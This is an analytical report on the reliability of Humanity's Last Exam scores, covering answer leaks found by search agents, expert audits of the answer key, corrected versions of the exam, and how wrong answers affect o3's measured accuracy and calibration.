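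Wang and colleagues looked for leaks on any site, using a language model to judge whether each page gave away the answer. They found leaks for 3 of their 149 questions, all of which Tongyi DeepResearch answered correctly. Without those 3, its total would fall from 37 correct answers to 34, a drop of 2 points, or about a fifth of its 9.4-point gain from search. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflated scores on these questions by up to 4%, apparently by comparing the agent's overall score with its score on the 77 questions where no suspicious web address turned up. But those 77 questions may be harder than the rest, so 2 points is the better estimate.

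Known leaks explain between half a point and 2 points of gains that usually run from 5 to 13. The share is probably at the low end for o3, because OpenAI's safeguards would have caught the most obvious cases, and the agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link in Scale's study. Grok 4's gain is less certain because Zoom found no mention of any filtering for it, but 13 points is far more than leaks added in either study.

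Leaks may account for more of the 2026 scores than of earlier ones, since copies of a test spread as it ages. Wang and colleagues found that Tongyi DeepResearch could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of MedMCQA, a 2022 set of medical exam questions.

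## Expert audits of the exam's answers

Experts who checked samples of HLE's answer key disputed between 15% and 29% of the answers they reviewed. Given that rate, wrong official answers, which lower scores, probably matter more to o3's result than leaked answers, which raise them.

### How wrong answers got through

Reviewers did not have to verify anything that would take more than five minutes. That is enough time to judge whether a research-level question is clear and follows the rules, but rarely enough to find a mistake deep in the solution.

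The difficulty filter kept the questions that models failed, so questions with wrong official answers were more likely to get through. A model that solves such a question correctly will not match the official answer, and neither will a model that makes a mistake different from the contributor's. The filter removes the question only if the models make the same mistake as the contributor or happen to guess the option wrongly marked as correct.

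Some invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 5% of them have wrong answers, and the models can solve 60% of the sound ones. The filter removes 570 of the 950 sound questions and keeps the other 380, along with all 50 that have wrong answers. Now 50 of 430 answers are wrong, or about 12%. In general, if w is the share of wrong answers among submissions and s is the share of sound questions the models can solve, the share of wrong answers after filtering is

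w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − s))

The filter concentrates errors more when the models are better. If they solve 80% of the sound questions, a 5% error rate among submitted answers becomes 21% among the questions that pass the filter. HLE's logged attempts suggest that the models may have solved around 80% of the sound questions. In that case, if contributors got only 3.5% of their answers wrong, 15.4% of the filtered questions would have wrong answers before any human review.

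### FutureHouse's audit

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for science, published an audit of the exam's chemistry and biology questions. It had tested an agent that searches scientific papers on these questions and noticed that some official answers looked wrong. The audit combined the agent's analysis with human expert review. FutureHouse concluded that 29 ± 3.7% of the text-only questions in these subjects had answers that conflict with published evidence. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes the disputed answers as incorrect or misleading, which is broader than false.

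The 3.7-point margin looks too narrow. A 95% margin of that size would require a simple random sample of about 580 questions, and HLE has only about 450 in biology, medicine and chemistry, including those with images. The 3.7 is more likely the standard error for a sample of about 150, which would make the 95% range roughly 22% to 36%.

One disputed question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element that physicists first made around that year. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, a discussion thread about the audit, Metacelsus gave the question as an example of one written as a "gotcha".

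One objection to the answer is that physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, which decay within milliseconds, so for nearly all of 2002 the Earth contained none. Another is that theory predicts oganesson would be a solid at room temperature and more reactive than the other noble gases. In the answer's defence, oganesson is in the noble gas column of the periodic table, and the year in the question is a hint that oganesson is the intended answer. People who agree on all these facts could still disagree about whether the answer is right.

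FutureHouse had an interest in finding many errors, since doing so would help advertise its error-finding agent. But the exam's own team then checked the same subjects and also found a high rate of disagreement.

### The exam team's reply

By September 2025 the exam's team had revised its paper in response. Phan and colleagues report an expert disagreement rate, the share of audited questions on which expert reviewers do not accept the official answer. They ran two audits of 200 questions each, using the students mentioned earlier. After the first, they removed or revised questions with the kinds of problems found in that audit. The second gave a rate of 15.4% for the public set. With a sample of 200, the margin of error is about 5 points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 10% and 20%.

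The team also had experts review a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions. The disagreement rate was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count a question as disputed.

Phan and colleagues give three reasons for caution about rates like FutureHouse's. The first is that a question needs several expert reviewers, because any one of them can be mistaken. Suppose three reviewers each wrongly reject 5% of sound answers, independently of one another. Together they will flag 14% of the sound answers if one rejection is enough, but less than 1% if it takes two. This is a good argument, but requiring two rejections can let a wrong answer through, because on a very narrow topic the lone dissenter may be the only reviewer who has read the right paper.

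Another reason is that some questions rest on a contributor's unpublished laboratory experience. Their answers can be right even when they conflict with the literature, but nobody outside the laboratory can confirm them, and a model has no obvious way of knowing them.

Another defence of the disputed answers is that some questions ask only for the most plausible option. The best of five options may still conflict with published work, so a literature search can flag a question that has a sensible answer. This defence works best for multiple-choice questions, which are a minority of the exam. It also fits poorly with the exam's own rules, because according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, questions should have unambiguous answers that experts in the field accept. If specialists reject an answer, the question has arguably failed that test, even if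 its writer can defend the answer.

Most of the gap between the exam team's 18% error rate and FutureHouse's 29% comes from how each defines an error. If an answer counts as wrong whenever a single reviewer disagrees with it, the exam team's figure rises by 7 points, and the remaining 4 are within FutureHouse's sampling error. The two sides disagree on facts mainly where a contributor's own results contradict published ones, and settling those cases could require repeating the experiments. Even under the exam team's more lenient standard, reviewers were not convinced by more than one in six of these answers.

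FutureHouse's 29% figure can't be extended to the whole exam, because the audit did not cover mathematics, the largest subject. Biology, medicine and chemistry make up 18% of HLE, so if 29% of their answers were wrong, that would be about 5% of all answers.

### Corrected versions of the exam

The errors that FutureHouse found in July had remained after the organisers' bug bounty, a public search for errors that ended in March. Three groups have since released corrected versions of the exam.

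| Version | Made by | Questions | Main changes | Highest scores mentioned here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio/Chem Gold | FutureHouse | 149 | biology and chemistry only, with answers that experts checked and corrected | Grok 4, 30.2%; Eigen-Agent, 48.3% with search |
| HLE-Rolling | the exam's team | changes over time | regular corrections and new questions | – |
| HLE-Verified | Alibaba | 2,500 | 1,143 questions revised and 689 marked as doubtful | Gemini 3 Pro, 48.2% |
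| HLE-Diamond | the exam's team | 1,000 | a refined subset, half reasoning and half knowledge | Claude Fable 5.2, 80.2% |

No score for o3 on any of these versions seems to have been published.

*Eigen-Agent* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest set of results on Bio/Chem Gold. GPT-5 scored 22.8%, Grok 4 30.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 18.8%. Their average of 23.9% is almost the same as their 24.1% average on the full original exam, so a clean answer key does not by itself make the questions easy. The comparison is rough, because the models may be better or worse at biology and chemistry than at other subjects, and each score on 149 questions has a margin of error of about 6 or 7 points. Tang and colleagues did not test o3. Their closest result is for a version of OpenAI's Deep Research running on o4-mini, which scored 22.8%.

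Agents that search the literature may also have an advantage on Bio/Chem Gold, since FutureHouse checked the answers against published evidence. When Tang and colleagues gave their agent a database of scientific papers in addition to web search, its accuracy rose from 25.3% to 41.4%. Their finished system, Eigen-Agent, reached 48.3%, while its underlying model, DeepSeek V3.1, scored 13.4% by itself.

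### What HLE-Verified found

Alibaba's revision covers the whole exam. According to *HLE-Verified*, outside specialists first judged each question, official answer and reference solution. Several models then tried each question eight times, and Alibaba's own experts made the final decision. They kept 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams proposed repairs for the faulty ones, which led to 1,143 revised questions. The experts could not establish whether the other 689 were valid.

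Many of the 1,143 revisions corrected only the reference solution, which plays no part in grading, so these counts do not mean that three quarters of the exam is wrong. Alibaba also attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where it thought experts could settle the answer. The remaining subjects make up about 22% of HLE, or 550 questions, and could account for most of the doubtful questions.

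Seven models took both versions, without the image questions. The "revised questions" are those where Alibaba changed the question or the official answer.

| Model | All questions, original (%) | All questions, corrected (%) | Revised questions, original (%) | Revised questions, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
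| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

For five of the seven models, the gain on all questions is about 26% of the gain on the revised ones. This implies that Alibaba changed the question or the answer for about a quarter of the text-only questions. The figures for DeepSeek and Qwen fit this pattern less well, but the paper's text gives slightly different gains for them, which imply 27% and 26%.

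Most official answers that needed fixing were wrong, rather than incomplete or badly formatted. Wrong answers made up about 70% of the answer defects in chemistry and 97% in biology and medicine. Among the questions that failed the first check, Alibaba judged a similar share of official answers invalid in mathematics (37%) and in biology and medicine (38%).

Models did surprisingly well on the questions Alibaba had corrected. Grok 4.1 Fast got 43% of them right but only about 24% of the rest. The difficulty filter can explain this, because an easy question could pass it only if its listed answer was wrong.

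A less flattering possibility is that the new answers lean towards what models tend to say, because Alibaba used models to propose repairs, although human experts made the final decision. That would raise every model's score, including those of Alibaba's own Qwen models. The results are consistent with both explanations. An independent group of experts could tell them apart by re-solving a sample of the revised questions without seeing any model's answer.

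Some researchers avoid the problem by using only the 668 questions that Alibaba left unchanged. *ODSA* (2026), which tests a way of combining several attempts by a model, dropped the questions with images and sampled 50 of the remaining 575. This makes the answer key more reliable, but the small sample makes the score noisy. At 50% accuracy, the margin of error on 50 questions is about 14 percentage points either way.

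### HLE-Diamond

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released HLE-Diamond on 22 September 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 80.2% on it and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 72.2%. These high scores are some evidence that the answer key is good, because at most about 20% of the key can be wrong unless Claude matched wrong answers.

The 80.2% score on HLE-Diamond does not show that models now do four times as well as o3 did with its 20.3%, because the subset has a different mix of questions and its selection removed an unknown amount of error from the answer key. The original exam also has a lower ceiling. If 15.4% of its answers are wrong, a model that matched all the correct answers and none of the wrong ones would score 84.6%. Running o3 on HLE-Diamond would show how much of the gap comes from better models. The questions in HLE-Rolling change, so two scores on it are comparable only if both models took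 the same edition.

### What wrong answers did to o3's score

Let e be the share of official answers that are wrong, and suppose that o3 never matches a wrong one. All of its credit then comes from the sound questions, and its accuracy on those is

score / (1 − e)

If 15.4% of the exam's 2,500 questions are flawed, about 2,115 are sound. o3 got 508 questions right, equal to 24.0% of that number. The audit's margin of error alone gives a range from 22.7% to 25.5%.

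The assumption that o3 never matches a wrong answer is a little too strong, because a model can make the same mistake as the contributor or guess the same wrong option. If o3 matched 10% of the wrong answers, its accuracy on sound questions would be 22.2%. The seven models in Alibaba's test scored between 8% and 20% on the original versions of the revised questions. Those scores overstate how often the models matched wrong answers, because some of the questions had faulty wording but correct answers.

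The calculation also treats every disputed answer as wrong, although some may be correct. Others are clearly wrong. For example, one official mathematics answer was a formula that gave the wrong result when Alibaba's experts worked through small cases.

Other cases are less clear. One question concerns speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. It asks how often the draft should be accepted if the two models are identical. The official answer was less than 100% of the time, because graphics chips round numbers differently when drafting and checking. Alibaba changed it to exactly 100%, which is correct in theory, but an engineer who had tested this on real hardware might reasonably prefer the original.

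The auditors were students, so the 15.4% estimate of the error rate could be too high if some of their objections were mistaken, or too low if they missed errors that a specialist would catch.

The 24% is an estimate of o3's accuracy on the sound questions. o3 would probably score higher on a fully repaired exam, because the repaired questions seem easier than the rest. The best stand-in for o3 is Grok 4.1 Fast, which scored 19.9% on the original text-only questions and 29.0% on Alibaba's version. If Alibaba's corrections are right, o3 might gain a similar amount and score in the high twenties.

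Correcting the key left the seven models Alibaba tested in the same order, except that it separated two that had been tied. This suggests that errors in the key rarely reverse a large difference between models, but they could affect a small one. The correction raised GPT-5.2's score by about 2 points more than Gemini 3 Pro's. In April 2025, o3 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 2 points, so a corrected key could have doubled that lead or erased it.

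Errors in the answer key also make models look more overconfident than they are, because some of their confident, correct answers are marked wrong. In Alibaba's test, the correction reduced calibration error by 7 to 10 points on the full set. Such errors probably account for part of o3's 34% calibration error too, though correcting them could make less difference because o3's stated confidence varied so widely.
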